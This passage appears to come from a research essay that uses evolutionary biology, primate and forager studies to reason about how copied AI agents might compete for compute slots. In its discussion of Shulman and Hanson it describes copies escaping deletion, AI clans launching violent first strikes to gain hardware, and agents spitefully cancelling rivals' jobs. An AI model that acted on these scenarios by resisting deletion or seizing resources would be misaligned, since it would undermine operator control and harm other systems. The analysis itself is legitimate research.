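In the last row, quarrels have reduced A's output and the operator has moved 20 slots to B. The gain inside A still adds 1.8 points to the overall contest-prone share, but the move to B subtracts 5.0. An observer of cluster A alone would see a rise from 50 to 54.5 percent under both rules, and might wrongly conclude that contest-prone agents were spreading overall.

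Biologists call this division of selection into within-group and between-group parts multilevel selection. The contest-prone share across the two clusters combined rises as long as A keeps at least 92 slots, so the outcome depends heavily on how many slots A loses to fighting. If A's agents formed a hierarchy in which lower-ranked agents yielded at once, they would waste little on fighting. A might then lose only a few slots, and the contest-prone agents at the top could keep spreading.

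*The cancellation effect at the group level* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2020) also shows that the evolution of cooperation can be significantly hindered when similar groups compete mainly with one another, because highly cooperative groups then face neighbours that are also cooperative and hard to beat. An operator who moved slots only between clusters running the same lineage would weaken selection against quarrelling in much the same way.

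### Hamilton's rule and near-identical copies

The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in 1964 how behaviour that helps others at a cost to oneself can spread. It does so if

rb > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring, and r is relatedness, a measure of how much likelier than chance the two are to share the heritable variant behind the behaviour. If an agent gives up a slot that would have brought it 0.1 more copies, and the recipient gains 0.3, yielding can spread when r is above one third. Between unrelated agents r is zero, so selection would not favour the sacrifice. Between exact copies r can be 1, and any help that brings in more than it costs would spread. Near-identical copies might therefore be expected to settle their disputes generously.

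But r depends only on the variant in question, not on similarity in the rest of the files. Suppose rewording puts a contest-prone instruction into one of 100 otherwise identical agents. Its neighbours all lack the instruction, so its relatedness to them for this variant is about zero, even though they share every weight. Relatedness rises only when the mutant has left copies that deal mostly with one another. Agents without a common ancestor can also count as related if they carry the same variant. A chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2011) treats kinship as only one of several kinds of association that can produce relatedness. Two companies would create another kind if they pasted the same instruction about sharing into their prompts.

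Even high relatedness may not lead to cooperation, because relatives may compete for the same slots. Taylor (1992) worked out this effect in *Altruism in viscous populations* for a population divided into patches. The version in which offspring are identical to their mothers fits copied agents best. Each patch, or server, has room for N agents. An agent can give up c to produce a total benefit of b, divided equally among all N agents, including itself. Each agent then leaves many copies. Each copy stays on its server with probability s and otherwise moves far away. All the copies on a server then compete for its N places.

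If R is the average relatedness between an agent and a copy made on its server, the net effect of the act on the helper's lineage is

W = −c + bR − s²(b − c)R.

The first two terms are Hamilton's rule. The third arises because the act adds b − c copies, a fraction s of them stay on the server, and each one that stays displaces another copy. The displaced copy is a native of the server with probability s, and natives are likely to be relatives.

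With ten agents per server and s = 0.9, R is about 0.37. If an act reduces the helper's fitness by c = 1 and produces a benefit of b = 5, Hamilton's rule without the third term gives −1 + 5 × 0.37 = +0.85, and helping should spread. The third term subtracts 0.81 × 4 × 0.37 = 1.20, so the total is −0.35 and helping dies out. Keeping more copies on their home server raises relatedness but also intensifies competition between relatives, and Taylor proved that the two effects cancel exactly for any N and any s. An act therefore spreads only if the helper's own share of the benefit, b/N, is greater than c, just as it would if the neighbours were unrelated.

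In the limiting case, competition is completely local. *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives* (West, Pen and Griffin, 2002) illustrates this with male fig wasps that fight inside a single fruit. Whatever one relative gains, an equally close relative loses on average. The same applies to agents in a cluster with a fixed number of slots if they never move elsewhere.

Queller (1994), in *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations*, showed that Hamilton's rule still gives the right answer if we measure relatedness (r) against local competitors rather than the whole population. If 90 percent of an agent's team-mates share its variant, but so do 90 percent of the agents it competes with for slots, r is zero. If only half its competitors share the variant, r is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Copies are therefore most likely to cooperate when they work in teams of close relatives and compete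 in a wider, more mixed population.

Gardner and West explain in *Spite and the scale of competition* that local competition can also favour spite, behaviour that harms both the actor and its target. If most agents on a cluster belong to one lineage, a member that uses some of its budget to cancel an unrelated agent's job frees a slot that will probably go to a relative. A lineage could then become peaceful among its own copies and aggressive towards other lineages, if agents could tell them apart.

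### When cooperation among copies can spread

Taylor's result depends on each patch having a fixed number of places. Platt and Bever (2009), in *Kin competition and the evolution of cooperation*, argue that relatives gain much more from helping one another when their group can grow as a result. They cite an experiment by Griffin and colleagues on bacteria that release iron-gathering molecules, which neighbouring cells can also use. Strains that produced these molecules became more common when bacteria competed across the whole population, but not when they competed only locally.

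Whitlock (2011) objects that local competition exactly cancels the benefits only under restrictive conditions. *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* lists several ways to escape the cancellation, including expansion into empty sites and groups of relatives that move together. Taylor found that help can also spread if offspring give it to one another just before they disperse, because they benefit from being together without later competing for the same places.

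Operators create some of these conditions unintentionally. On rented cloud machines, a lineage whose copies cooperate can use its extra earnings to rent more slots, so it grows, with or without displacing other lineages. On a cluster with a fixed quota, equally productive cooperation leaves the lineage with the same number of slots. An operator who copies a whole successful team onto new machines reproduces a group of relatives that moves together.

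The benefits also have to go to the lineages that provide them. Lo and Zhao apply this to AI systems that help people in ways that reduce their own reproduction. If the help increases people's support for every lineage equally, competitors gain as much support as the helpful lineage without reproducing less, so selection does not favour helping. People can change this by directing their support to the systems that helped. The condition for complete helpfulness then resembles Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of that targeting in place of relatedness. Deference between agents faces a similar obstacle, because when one agent's readiness to yield makes the whole cluster run more smoothly, agents that never yield benefit just as much.

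### Copies that act as a clan

Hamilton's rule describes which variants spread, and it applies whether or not agents value their copies. Being copied does not make an agent value its copies. An agent acts on the weights, prompt and memory it inherited. If these direct it to finish its own job as fast as possible, it may compete for a slot with an exact copy as readily as with an unrelated agent. Many rounds of selection might favour variants that compete less with their relatives, but the first generation has only the dispositions that training and its prompt gave it.

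In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered copies that would care about one another. The copies are emulations, programs that would imitate particular human brains closely enough to do their work. A "superorganism" is a group of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Shulman extended the argument to intelligent software in general in a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

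Shulman expected competition for computing power to favour superorganisms. As long as an emulation could earn more than its hardware cost to rent, people would make more copies, until wages only just covered the rent. A lineage that was even modestly more productive could then outbid the rest. It could gain this advantage by saving an emulation at its most alert, running a fresh copy for each short task and deleting the copy afterwards. This would work better in a superorganism, whose members would accept deletion, than among copies concerned for themselves, which would rather escape.

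An emulation might care about the copies made from it but not about its "copy-siblings", the other copies of the same original. Shulman argued that loyalty between siblings could still develop. If A is about to create B and C and cares equally about both, A has a reason to make them care about each other. Regularly replacing every copy with a fresh one from the same saved state would then keep their values from drifting apart. In Price equation terms, this replacement removes heritable variance within a clan of copies, so selection acts only between clans.

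Such a clan could have a strict hierarchy without any member seeking status. Shulman imagined copies of a few saved states staffing an entire army, bureaucracy and police force. Relations between clans might be far more violent. A superorganism could launch a first strike in which it expected to lose 90 percent of its members, because it could quickly replace them on new hardware built with the spoils of the war.

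In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argued that shared values are hard to maintain. When parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values tend to diverge, and detecting and correcting this may not be worth the effort. Resetting every copy to one saved state would avoid divergence but would also discard what the copies had learned in different jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge that learning into a single mind. He added that shared values do not guarantee coordination. Hanson thought property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains Shulman described, since an emulation could agree before being copied that each copy would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

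They disagree mainly about scale. Hanson accepted that workers copied from one intensively trained emulation would coordinate somewhat better than strangers, but saw no reason why this would greatly increase coordination in larger groups. Both arguments are theoretical and assume minds that inherit human feelings about survival and loyalty. A language model agent may act on something similar learned from human writing, but only experiments on how agents treat their own copies could measure how strongly.

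## Animals: scarcity, rank and conflict among close kin

More than forty years of primate research suggests that shortage plays a smaller part in forming hierarchies than one might guess. Primatologists have been studying a narrower version of the common belief that hunger makes animals fight and that fighting sorts them into a hierarchy. The expectation that copied agents would form ranks when computing power runs short draws on this common belief.

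In 1980 Richard Wrangham proposed that female primates live with their relatives because together they can defend rich patches of food, such as fruiting trees, against other groups. In 1989 Carel van Schaik considered competition within the group. He argued that when one female can keep the others off a patch, females should form strict hierarchies and support their kin in fights. Rank should matter little when food is too scattered to guard. Sterck, Watts and van Schaik combined these ideas in 1997 into what primatologists call the socioecological model. Wright, Galbany and colleagues (2020), in *Dominance rank but not body size influences female reproductive success*, summarise its prediction that high-ranking females should be better fed and have more offspring where good food is clumped, but not where food is poor and evenly spread.

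In this model, rank depends more on whether food can be defended than on how hungry the animals are. A half-starved troop feeding on thinly scattered leaves could have little hierarchy, while a well-fed troop could form a steep one around a single tree. By the same reasoning, the total number of processors on a cluster would matter less than how many of them one agent can keep the others from using.

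### Shortage or defensibility

Experimenters can vary the layout of food separately from its quantity. In 1993 James Grant and R. T. Guha reported that convict cichlids, an aggressive freshwater fish, monopolised and defended food more when it arrived in clumps than when it was scattered. In the 1960s Charles Southwick changed the quantity instead, halving the food of a captive group of rhesus monkeys, and aggression fell. During a food shortage on Cayo Santiago, an island off Puerto Rico where rhesus monkeys range freely, James Loy found that the monkeys fought, groomed and played less. Hungry animals apparently save their energy for finding food. A milder shortage might increase aggression, as in the models where aggression peaks at a moderate supply.

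Macaques on the same island, Cayo Santiago, compete for food even though staff supply plenty of it. The island has no predators, and staff also provide water, but a few animals can monopolise the feeders and females compete over them (Pavez-Fox, Siracusa and colleagues, 2025, *Socioecological drivers of injuries and aggression in female and male rhesus macaques*). Staff provide about 0.23 kilograms of commercial feed per monkey each day, yet access to it varies with social rank (Morcillo, Steiner and colleagues, 2020, *Hurricane-induced demographic changes in a non-human primate population*). Agents would be in the same position on a cluster with idle processors behind one overloaded gateway. They could compete for access to the gateway even though the cluster had enough computing power for all of them.

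Pavez-Fox and colleagues also tested whether larger groups fight more, as expected if having more monkeys at the same feeders leads to more contests. In ten years of records from six groups, aggression within the group was rarest at intermediate group sizes, for both females and males. This fits the idea of an optimal group size. Large groups have more internal rivalry, but they are better at defending resources against other groups.

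The frequency of aggression did not reliably predict injury. Males attacked one another least in mid-sized groups, but males in small groups had the highest risk of injury, perhaps because clashes with other groups caused much of the damage. Similarly, an operator could not tell from the number of disputes in a cluster's logs how much budget they had wasted.

Mountain gorillas test the model where food is abundant, since they eat herbs that grow plentifully all year throughout their range. The model predicts that they will have weak dominance relationships and gain no benefit from high rank. Dominance relationships among the females are weak, but Wright and colleagues found that higher-ranking females still had shorter intervals between births. They estimated the body size of 34 wild females in Rwanda from photographs, using parallel laser beams for scale, and had data on 29 birth intervals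 for 16 of them. The intervals averaged 44.5 months and were 2.6 months shorter for each standard deviation increase in rank. Body size explained neither rank nor birth intervals.

This evidence is thin, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect runs from 0.2 to 5.2 months and rank had no detectable effect on infant deaths. If the result holds, though, rank can bring some advantage even where food is neither scarce nor easy to guard.

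### Shade after Hurricane Maria

On 20 September 2017, Hurricane Maria struck Cayo Santiago, home to a colony of rhesus macaques, and destroyed 63 percent of the vegetation. In the following years, temperatures in the open often passed 40°C. Shaded ground was about 7°C cooler, and shade was now scarce and vital. *Ecological disturbance alters the adaptive benefits of social ties* (Testard, Shergold and colleagues, 2024) reports that the macaques became less aggressive and more tolerant of each other. Rhesus macaques are among the most despotic primates, and researchers who study the colony had at first predicted more aggression and less tolerance.

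They used ten years of observations on 790 adults in seven groups, and took a monkey's willingness to stay within two metres of another as a sign of tolerance. Average closeness on their measure rose from 0.18 before the storm to 0.58 in the year after it, then fell, but was still above the old level five years later. Aggression also declined, although the monkeys spent more time close together and had less shade to share. The island's population stayed at about 1,500, so more available partners cannot explain the change. The monkeys were also not simply crowding into the same strips of shade at midday, since closeness in the cool of the morning almost doubled and 41 percent of the close encounters recorded in the summer of 2019 took place in the open.

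More tolerant monkeys were also more likely to survive after the storm. Of the 431 adults in the survival analysis, 155 died in the following five years. Each additional 12.7 partners (one standard deviation) was associated with a 42 percent lower risk of death. Before the storm, in a sample of 617 adults with 111 deaths, the number of partners made no detectable difference to survival. Neither giving nor receiving aggression predicted survival in either period.

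Shade differs from a feeder in ways that may explain this. Several monkeys can use one patch at once, and Testard theorises, according to Michigan Public (2024), that aggression raises a monkey's body heat, which would defeat the purpose of sitting in the shade. In Brown's terms, a monkey would lose more by guarding the shade than it gained. A computing slot that runs one job at a time resembles the feeder, while a data store that many agents can read at once is closer to shade. If a dispute slowed the data store for everyone, the agent that started the dispute would be slowed too.

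A change in feeding may also partly explain the fall in aggression. Until the hurricane, staff put out food at three open feeding stations. Afterwards, according to Morcillo and colleagues, they distributed it along trails. Scattered food is harder to monopolise, so the monkeys may have had less reason to fight. Testard and colleagues consider changes in feeding unlikely to explain the new sociability. They also found that closeness in the hot afternoon predicted survival better than closeness in the morning, which suggests that heat mattered. That is good evidence that tolerance was beneficial, but weaker evidence of why aggression fell. Both explanations could involve how easy or worthwhile a resource is to guard, since the food had become harder to guard and the shade may never have been worth guarding.

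Selection cannot have produced so fast a change, because the monkeys' behaviour shifted within a year and few females on the island give birth before the age of four. Instead, individual monkeys changed their behaviour. Among the 258 monkeys with data from before and after the storm, intolerant ones that became more tolerant survived longer, while further change made no clear difference to those already tolerant. Testard and colleagues think a more tolerant population might evolve if tolerance is heritable and conditions stay the same. The primatologist Jorg Massen, who was not involved, cautioned in an interview with Daniel (2024) that "we shouldn't overestimate" such flexibility, and wondered what hormonal or genetic mechanism lay behind it.

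The same confusion could arise on a cluster. If the operator removes half the slots and disputes fall the next morning, the agents have responded to the shortage, because selection acts only over rounds of copying. An experimenter could check by making the same cut with copying switched off.

The monkeys' shortage was also less severe than a full cluster's. Morcillo and colleagues analysed the years of three major hurricanes, including Maria, and found that fertility fell while survival held steady. The population's underlying growth rate was 10.8 percent in hurricane years and 12.3 percent in others. One monkey could therefore survive in the shade without displacing another from the population. On the 100-slot cluster, the software deletes half the agents every day no matter how well they get on, so tolerance could change which agents survive but not how many.

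*Sociability Under Anthropogenic Change* describes more frequent contact among Atlantic spotted dolphins, and among red-backed fairy wrens, after other disasters displaced them. Contact is weaker evidence than a fall in aggression, since displaced animals may meet more often because they have fewer places to go.

### How much rank raises reproduction

Even where animals do form a hierarchy, selection can favour seeking a high place in it only if that place brings more descendants. Shivani, Huchard and Lukas (2022), in *The effect of dominance rank on female reproductive success in social mammals*, pooled 444 estimates of this link from 187 studies of 86 species. They expressed each estimate as a correlation r and then converted it with a standard formula that makes correlations easier to average:

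z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

The mean z was 0.28, equivalent to an r of about 0.27, so rank accounted for roughly 7 percent of the variation in reproductive success. Individual z values ranged from −0.89 to +1.33.

To interpret the average, Shivani and colleagues simulated groups of twelve female macaques that had two offspring each on average. The mean z was 0.88 when the number of offspring followed rank as closely as possible, 0.32 when only the top two females reliably had the most offspring, and 0.18 when only the top female did. The real average is close to 0.32, the value expected if the top two ranks brought more offspring and the order below them made no difference.

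The true figure is probably lower, because statistically significant results were about four times as likely to be published as clearly non-significant ones, and researchers have favoured species with obvious hierarchies. In less than 5 percent of mammal species, one female breeds while others help her, but these species supplied 12 percent of the estimates.

Shivani and colleagues did not find the greater benefits of rank they had expected where resources were limited and easy to monopolise. The benefits were no larger in harsh and unpredictable climates. Fruit-eaters, whose food they had classed as easy to monopolise, had the lowest average benefit of any diet group, at 0.21. Captive females gained about as much from rank as wild ones. These comparisons mostly assign one climate and one diet to a whole species, so they could miss the effect of a drought on a particular troop.

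The social setting mattered more. Rank had a larger effect at higher population densities. The effect was by far the largest in species such as meerkats, where a single dominant female does most of the breeding. The average effect in those species was 0.58, compared with 0.25 in species where several females breed in a stable group. Where several females bred, rank had a smaller effect in larger groups, possibly because a dominant female cannot control so many others.

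By analogy, the copying rule may matter more than the amount of hardware. If the software copies only the top agent in each team, high rank will bring many descendants even on a half-empty cluster. If it copies every agent that earns above a threshold, rank will help only as far as it raises earnings. The managers of Cayo Santiago sometimes remove monkeys to limit the population, and they ignore rank when they do. They take either whole groups or individuals picked at random within an age and sex.

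Rank within a group can also matter less than being in a good group. Shivani and colleagues give the example of a small group in which the dominant female has three offspring and the subordinate has two, and a better-sized group in which the dominant female has four and the others have three each. A subordinate in the better-sized group does as well as the dominant female in the small one. Selection might then favour a readiness to join the right group and accept a low rank in it.

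High-ranking animals may resist parasites better because they eat better, or they may catch more of them because others seek their company. Pavez-Fox, Escabi-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) found in *Trade-offs between sociality and gastrointestinal parasite infection* that, among 100 Cayo Santiago monkeys, high status was associated with a lower risk of protozoan infection at older ages. An agent that coordinates a team would be similarly exposed through contact, since it reads messages from every member and any message could contain harmful instructions.

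### Which rank to measure

The apparent benefit of rank also depends on how researchers measure it. *The Effect of Social Rank on Reproductive Traits Depends on Rank Metric* (White, Höner and colleagues, 2026) compared two measures using 28 years of data on 481 spotted hyenas in Tanzania's Ngorongoro Crater. Ordinal rank is an animal's position in the hierarchy, counted from the top. Standardised rank adjusts that position for group size, running from 1 at the top to −1 at the bottom. The fifth-ranked hyenas in a clan of 10 and a clan of 50 have the same ordinal rank, but their standardised ranks are 0.11 and 0.84.

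Ordinal rank clearly predicted four of the six traits better: cub survival, the age at which females first gave birth, the number of cubs a male sired in a year, and the rank of the females he mated with. This suggests that priority of access matters, because a hyena's share of a carcass depends on how many others can push in ahead of it. Neither measure helped predict the age at which males first sired cubs.

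Standardised rank better predicted the interval between births. White and colleagues suggest that higher-ranking hyenas interrupt low-ranking mothers' nursing at the communal den, where the mothers cannot easily avoid them. These explanations are tentative because the study did not measure food intake or stress directly, and only three of its six predictions about which rank measure would do better were correct.

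An analyst studying agents would face the same choice. In a simple queue, only the number of agents ahead affects the wait, so fifth place is as good among 50 agents as among 10. If lower-ranked agents also do favours for those above them, the number below matters too. An analyst who used the wrong measure might miss a benefit of rank.

Even when high rank brings a large benefit, selection need not favour status-seeking. Hyena cubs inherit their mother's rank, and males that join a new clan start at the bottom and wait their turn. White and colleagues therefore doubt that any intrinsic quality explains why high-ranking males sire more cubs.

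### Whether the same animals rise again

Chase and Lindquist recount a 2002 experiment by Ivan Chase and colleagues in which about 27 percent of groups of four cichlids returned to their original rank order when the fish met again. Four fish can be ranked in 24 ways, so chance alone would restore the original order about 4 percent of the time. Something about the individual fish therefore carried over from the first meeting to the second.

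Rank carried over less than contests between two fish would suggest. A group of four contains six pairs. If each pair had independently repeated its earlier result 94 percent of the time, as the isolated pairs did, 69 percent of the groups (0.94⁶) would have returned to the same order. In *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, Chase, Tovey and Murch (2003) compared isolated pairs with pairs inside groups of three or four, and again found that the social setting strongly affected the basic properties of dominance. An operator who used one-on-one contests to find the most domineering agent could therefore misjudge which one would dominate a team.

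Inherited differences can still affect rank. Overli (2004) describes two lines of rainbow trout, one bred for a strong release of the stress hormone cortisol and the other for a weak release. When researchers paired fish from the two lines, the fish from the weak-release line usually became dominant. Overli adds that such traits predispose an animal to a certain rank, at least in a stable and predictable setting.

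The breeders had selected for a hormone response, and a difference in dominance came with it. Dominance was a correlated trait, meaning one that changes because it is tied to another trait under selection. Similarly, an operator who kept only the agents that carry on undisturbed after an error might end up with agents that are slower to yield, even if the operator never looked at how they treat one another.

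### Brothers, clones and intruders

Copied agents can resemble one another far more than monkeys or trout do, so animals that compete with siblings or clones are a closer comparison. Male fig wasps fight over females inside the fig where they hatched, sometimes against their brothers. Stuart West and colleagues compared species in 2001 and found that fighting was no milder where males were more closely related, but was more severe where males had fewer future chances to mate.

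In Taylor's model, local competition can cancel the benefit of sparing a relative, which helps explain why kinship made no difference. The effect of future chances resembles Grafen's desperado effect. Shared ancestry might similarly do little to restrain agents facing deletion on a cluster with fixed slots. But brothers share only part of their genes, so exact copies might behave differently. The wasps might also behave differently if males could reliably tell brothers from strangers.

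In some animal groups, conflict stays low only while the top position is filled. Among meerkats and naked mole-rats, one female usually does most of the breeding in a group made up largely of her relatives. Her subordinates rarely fight among themselves while she holds her position, but Clutton-Brock and Huchard report that her death often leads to repeated and protracted fights over who replaces her. A team of AI copies under a permanent coordinator might also show little conflict until the coordinator is deleted.

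The effect of kinship on the benefit of rank also varies. Shivani and colleagues found that rank made more difference among closer relatives in species with a single breeding female, but slightly less in other species. They also cite an experiment on house mice in which the estimates ranged from 0.08 to 0.80, depending on how closely the group members were related.

The Amazon molly, an all-female freshwater fish, is a better match for copied agents because a mother's daughters are genetic copies of her. In 2017 David Bierbach, Kate Laskowski and Max Wolf reported that clones separated at birth and raised in nearly identical conditions still developed consistent differences in behaviour. Individuals can therefore behave differently without inherited variation, so different behaviour in two copied agents would not show that their files differed in any way that mattered.

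The same three researchers had shown in 2016 that experience can determine rank among clones. They arranged for young mollies to always win, always lose or do some of each during their first two months. The winner effect persisted five months later, when the fish formed hierarchies as adults and those that had only won were consistently at the top. Fish that had only lost tended to end up in the middle, above those with mixed experience, so rank did not simply fall with the number of defeats.

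Winning had a lasting effect on the fish, but they could not pass it to their daughters through their genes, so breeding from the top-ranked fish probably would not produce a more dominant line. Copying the top-ranked agent could produce one if the copies also received its memory.

Amber Makowicz and colleagues found that mollies can distinguish between clonal lineages, prefer the company of their clonal sisters and are more aggressive towards unrelated clones. But mollies still fight within their own clone. Carolyn Doran, Bierbach and Laskowski found that clones familiar with one another were more aggressive than clones that had not met, although in many animals familiarity reduces fighting. We therefore can't assume that copied agents would become more peaceful as they learned to recognise one another.

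Social aphids can be altruistic in their own clone's colony and selfish in another's. Some species live in galls, hollow growths on a plant, where members of a clone risk their lives to defend the colony against predators. In 2001 Patrick Abbot, James Withgott and Nancy Moran used genetic markers to show that aphids from other clones often move into these colonies. The intruders contributed less to defence and developed faster towards reproducing.

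This conditional behaviour presumably evolved over many generations in which clones mixed, a history that a newly copied agent lacks. If such an agent did favour its own lineage, though, a safety test that used only its own copies would overstate how cooperative it would be on a shared cluster, so the test should also include agents from other lineages.

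## Human groups: scarcity, sharing and inequality

Some societies of foragers, people who live on wild plants, game and fish, had nobody who could give orders, while others had hereditary nobles and slaves. Hunger does not explain the difference well, since some of the most unequal foragers lived beside large salmon runs on the Pacific coast of North America.

In 1978 the anthropologists Rada Dyson-Hudson and Eric Alden Smith applied Brown's argument about animal territories to people. They expected foragers to defend land where food is dense and predictable, because the food gained is then worth the effort of guarding it. Defending land need not lead to inequality, since every family might hold a similar plot. Smith, Mattison and DiNapoli argue in *Institutionalized Inequality in Small-Scale Societies* (2022) that lasting inequality also requires some patches to be much richer than others.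 The owners of a rich patch can then let others use it in return for labour or loyalty.

Suppose a family with a salmon stream can catch and dry 12 units of fish alone, or 30 with two helpers. If each helper could get 5 units elsewhere, the family can offer each of them slightly more than 5 and keep almost 20. If each could get 9 elsewhere, the family would have to give them 18 in total and keep 12, the same as it had alone. The family's advantage therefore depends on the helpers' alternatives as well as on the stream. Similarly, an agent that held the only credentials for a paid service could demand a lot from other agents, but it could demand less if another agent also had credentials, even if the service handled no more requests.

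### Who controls the salmon

Smith and Codding (2021), in *Ecological variation and institutionalized inequality in hunter-gatherer societies*, tested several explanations for inequality on 89 societies along the Pacific coast. They gave each society one point each for ranked kin groups, unequal distribution of food, and slavery. Their models accounted for the societies' shared history and for similarities between neighbours. Scores were higher where people relied more on clumped aquatic food, mostly salmon, than on wild plants, and where they owned the sites that supplied it. Population pressure, warfare and the difficulty of coordinating larger groups had little or no correlation with inequality.

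*Explaining Inequality in Northwest Coast and Native California Societies*, a later review by Smith and Codding, considered six explanations for inequality and found robust support for only one, that part of the group controlled dense, predictable and clumped resources. The evidence comes from one coast, and it is unclear whether ownership caused inequality or resulted from it, since powerful families may have created the property rights that kept them powerful. The link between inequality and diet is stronger evidence, because those families could not have created the salmon runs.

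Salmon provided half or more of the diet in most Northwest Coast societies. Each run lasted only a month or two, and people caught the fish mainly at stream mouths, so a few relatives could control access. The fish were so numerous that the main limit was the labour of preserving them, which gave the owners a reason to attract workers. Chiefs directed this work, but commoners could move to any group where they had kin, so too much coercion might drive them away.

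According to *The evolution of leader–follower reciprocity*, slaves made up 7 to 15 percent of a typical community on this coast. They could not leave, and the paper argues that leaders rely more on domination when followers cannot escape or retaliate. In most of Native California, by contrast, chiefs had some administrative duties but little power or wealth, and there was no slavery.

Shortage made existing rank more valuable. Northwest Coast titleholders fared much better than commoners or slaves when food ran low. They mostly inherited their position, and Smith and colleagues found little sign that a feared warrior could fight his way into the elite. Heirs still had to justify their rank by accumulating wealth, holding feasts and making alliances.

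Some evidence does not fit the defence argument. In *Territoriality Among Human Foragers*, Cashdan (1983) compared four Bushman groups in southern Africa and found that the most territorial lived where resources were sparsest and most variable. David Graeber and David Wengrow raise a different objection in *Many Seasons Ago*. They interpret the absence of slavery further south as a rejection of it, and argue that scholars have severely underrated foragers' political creativity. If they are right, two peoples with the same food supply could develop different hierarchies because they chose different rules.

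### Sharing as insurance

People can also respond to unpredictable food by sharing it. A hunter who makes a kill on one day in four and eats alone has no fresh meat on 75 percent of days. If six such hunters share every kill and their luck is independent, they go without on only about 18 percent of days (0.75⁶). They get no more meat on average, but it arrives more steadily. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* cites comparative evidence that variable resources favour equality for this reason, and names the Ju/'hoansi and the Hadza as markedly egalitarian foragers.

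Hunters have a reason to tolerate requests for a share, because they may later need to ask for one themselves. *An evolutionary perspective on social inequality and health disparities* describes such requests as a strategy that benefits the whole population. It also points out that foragers have less to gain from exploiting one another, because each person's physical effort limits how much there is to take.

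This kind of insurance fails when a drought leaves everyone short at once. Agents that are busy at different hours could insure one another by lending idle slots, but on the 100-slot cluster all 200 agents need a slot at the same moment and only half can have one. Human sharing is therefore a poor guide to that cluster, although it may be a good guide to one where agents are busy at different times.

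### When subordinates combine

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm gave a more political explanation of equality among foragers. In an extract from 1993 on P2P Foundation's *Intentional Levelling To Maintain Socio-Political Equality*, he suggests that hierarchy seems absent in these societies because followers dominate their leaders, an arrangement he called a reverse dominance hierarchy. An American Scientist review of his later book stresses that, on this view, egalitarian people still compete, but they remain equal because subordinates act together, aggressively and vigilantly, against anyone who tries to dominate.

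Boehm drew his evidence from a survey of ethnographic reports on foragers and other societies. In these reports people criticised and ridiculed overbearing leaders, disobeyed or deserted them, and in extreme cases killed them. The reports show that people resist domination. They are weaker evidence that resistance is what keeps a society equal, because the same societies often share food and let families move away, either of which would also limit a bully.

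A coalition can remove the reward for dominance without being stronger than the bully in every encounter. Return to the hawk-dove game, with a slot worth 6 and a lost fight costing 10. Suppose an agent tries to seize a slot, and the others combine to stop it with probability q, in which case it gets no slot and loses 10. Its average payoff is

6(1 − q) − 10q = 6 − 16q.

This falls below zero once q is above 0.375. Selection would then disfavour attempts to seize slots, even though most of them might still succeed.

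Whether the others will act together is less certain. Suppose a bully takes a total of 6 units a round from five agents, so each loses 1.2 on average, and stopping it for good uses up 10 units. An agent acting alone would need nine rounds to recover those units, while five agents splitting them equally would need only two. But each agent does best if the other four contribute and it does not, so the coalition may never form. If it did form, agents that never helped would leave more copies than those that did, unless the coalition also penalised them.

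A coalition may also come to dominate others. If an operator let agents suspend a bully by majority vote, a lineage that made up most of the cluster could use the vote to remove its rivals.

In *Toward an evolutionary ecology of (in)equality*, Smith, Smith and Codding (2023) discuss Boehm's kind of explanation alongside one based on shared risk and gains from cooperation. The two are compatible, since people who depend on shared meat have a strong reason to resist anyone who takes more than their share. Smith, Smith and Codding also define "egalitarian" as having muted differences in status and power within categories of age and gender. A society that restrained ambitious men could therefore count as egalitarian even if men as a group had authority over women.

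Another objection is that Boehm drew on outsiders' recent accounts, and modern foragers may be more equal than their ancestors because other peoples have pushed them onto poor land. Anthropologists dispute this, but the unequal societies of the Northwest Coast show that foraging alone does not guarantee equality.

### Men's status and their children

If levelling removed the whole reward for high status, high-status men among foragers should have no more children than other men. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) pooled 288 statistical associations from 46 studies. The studies measured status by physical formidability, hunting skill, wealth or political influence, and reproductive success by measures such as the number of wives, births or surviving children.

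The average effect of status in humans was 0.19 (95 percent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.31) on the z scale that Shivani and colleagues used for female mammals. Status therefore accounted for less than 4 percent of the variation. The corresponding effect size for male rank and mating success in other primates was 0.80. The human average mixes several measures, but the estimates for men's mating success alone were also low, at 0.20 in polygynous societies and 0.13 in monogamous ones.

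The effect hardly depended on how people got their food. It was 0.18 among foragers, 0.17 among people who tend gardens and 0.18 among farmers. It was 0.29 among herders, but that figure came from only 15 results and did not differ significantly from the others. The kind of status also made little difference. Marriage rules mattered more, since the effect on surviving children was 0.30 in polygynous societies and 0.19 in monogamous ones.

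Foragers seem to limit the reward for status without removing it. One likely reason is that they direct levelling at bullies, while prestige still brings benefits. Successful hunters attract allies and more fertile, productive wives, according to studies that von Rueden and Jaeggi cite. Von Rueden and Jaeggi could not test this explanation with their own data, because a trait such as physical size can bring both fear and respect.

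*Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* similarly found that reproductive inequality in 90 human populations varied little with how people made a living. It suggests that norms favouring monogamy, or at least limiting polygyny, stop wealthy men from converting all their wealth into children. The 100-slot cluster has a comparable limit, because its software copies each agent only once a night however much it earns.

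The correlation does not show that selection favoured status-seeking itself. Most of the studies measured traits that tend to confer status, such as strength or hunting skill, and a strong man may care little about rank. Good health could also explain the correlation by making men both better hunters and more fertile. The causation could also be reversed, since children might raise a man's status by giving him more allies.

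Von Rueden and Jaeggi note that a high-status man's success may come from a favourable combination of genes, which mutation and sexual reproduction break up in later generations. People may also share a flexible tendency to seek status when they are strong or clever, in which case differences in ambition would not reflect different genes for ambition. Von Rueden and Jaeggi still regard their result as consistent with an evolved desire for status. Exact copying would keep a successful combination together, so a correlation of 0.19 between rank and number of copies could have a more lasting effect among agents than among people, provided that the agents' rank came from something in their files.

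### Forming ranks in the laboratory

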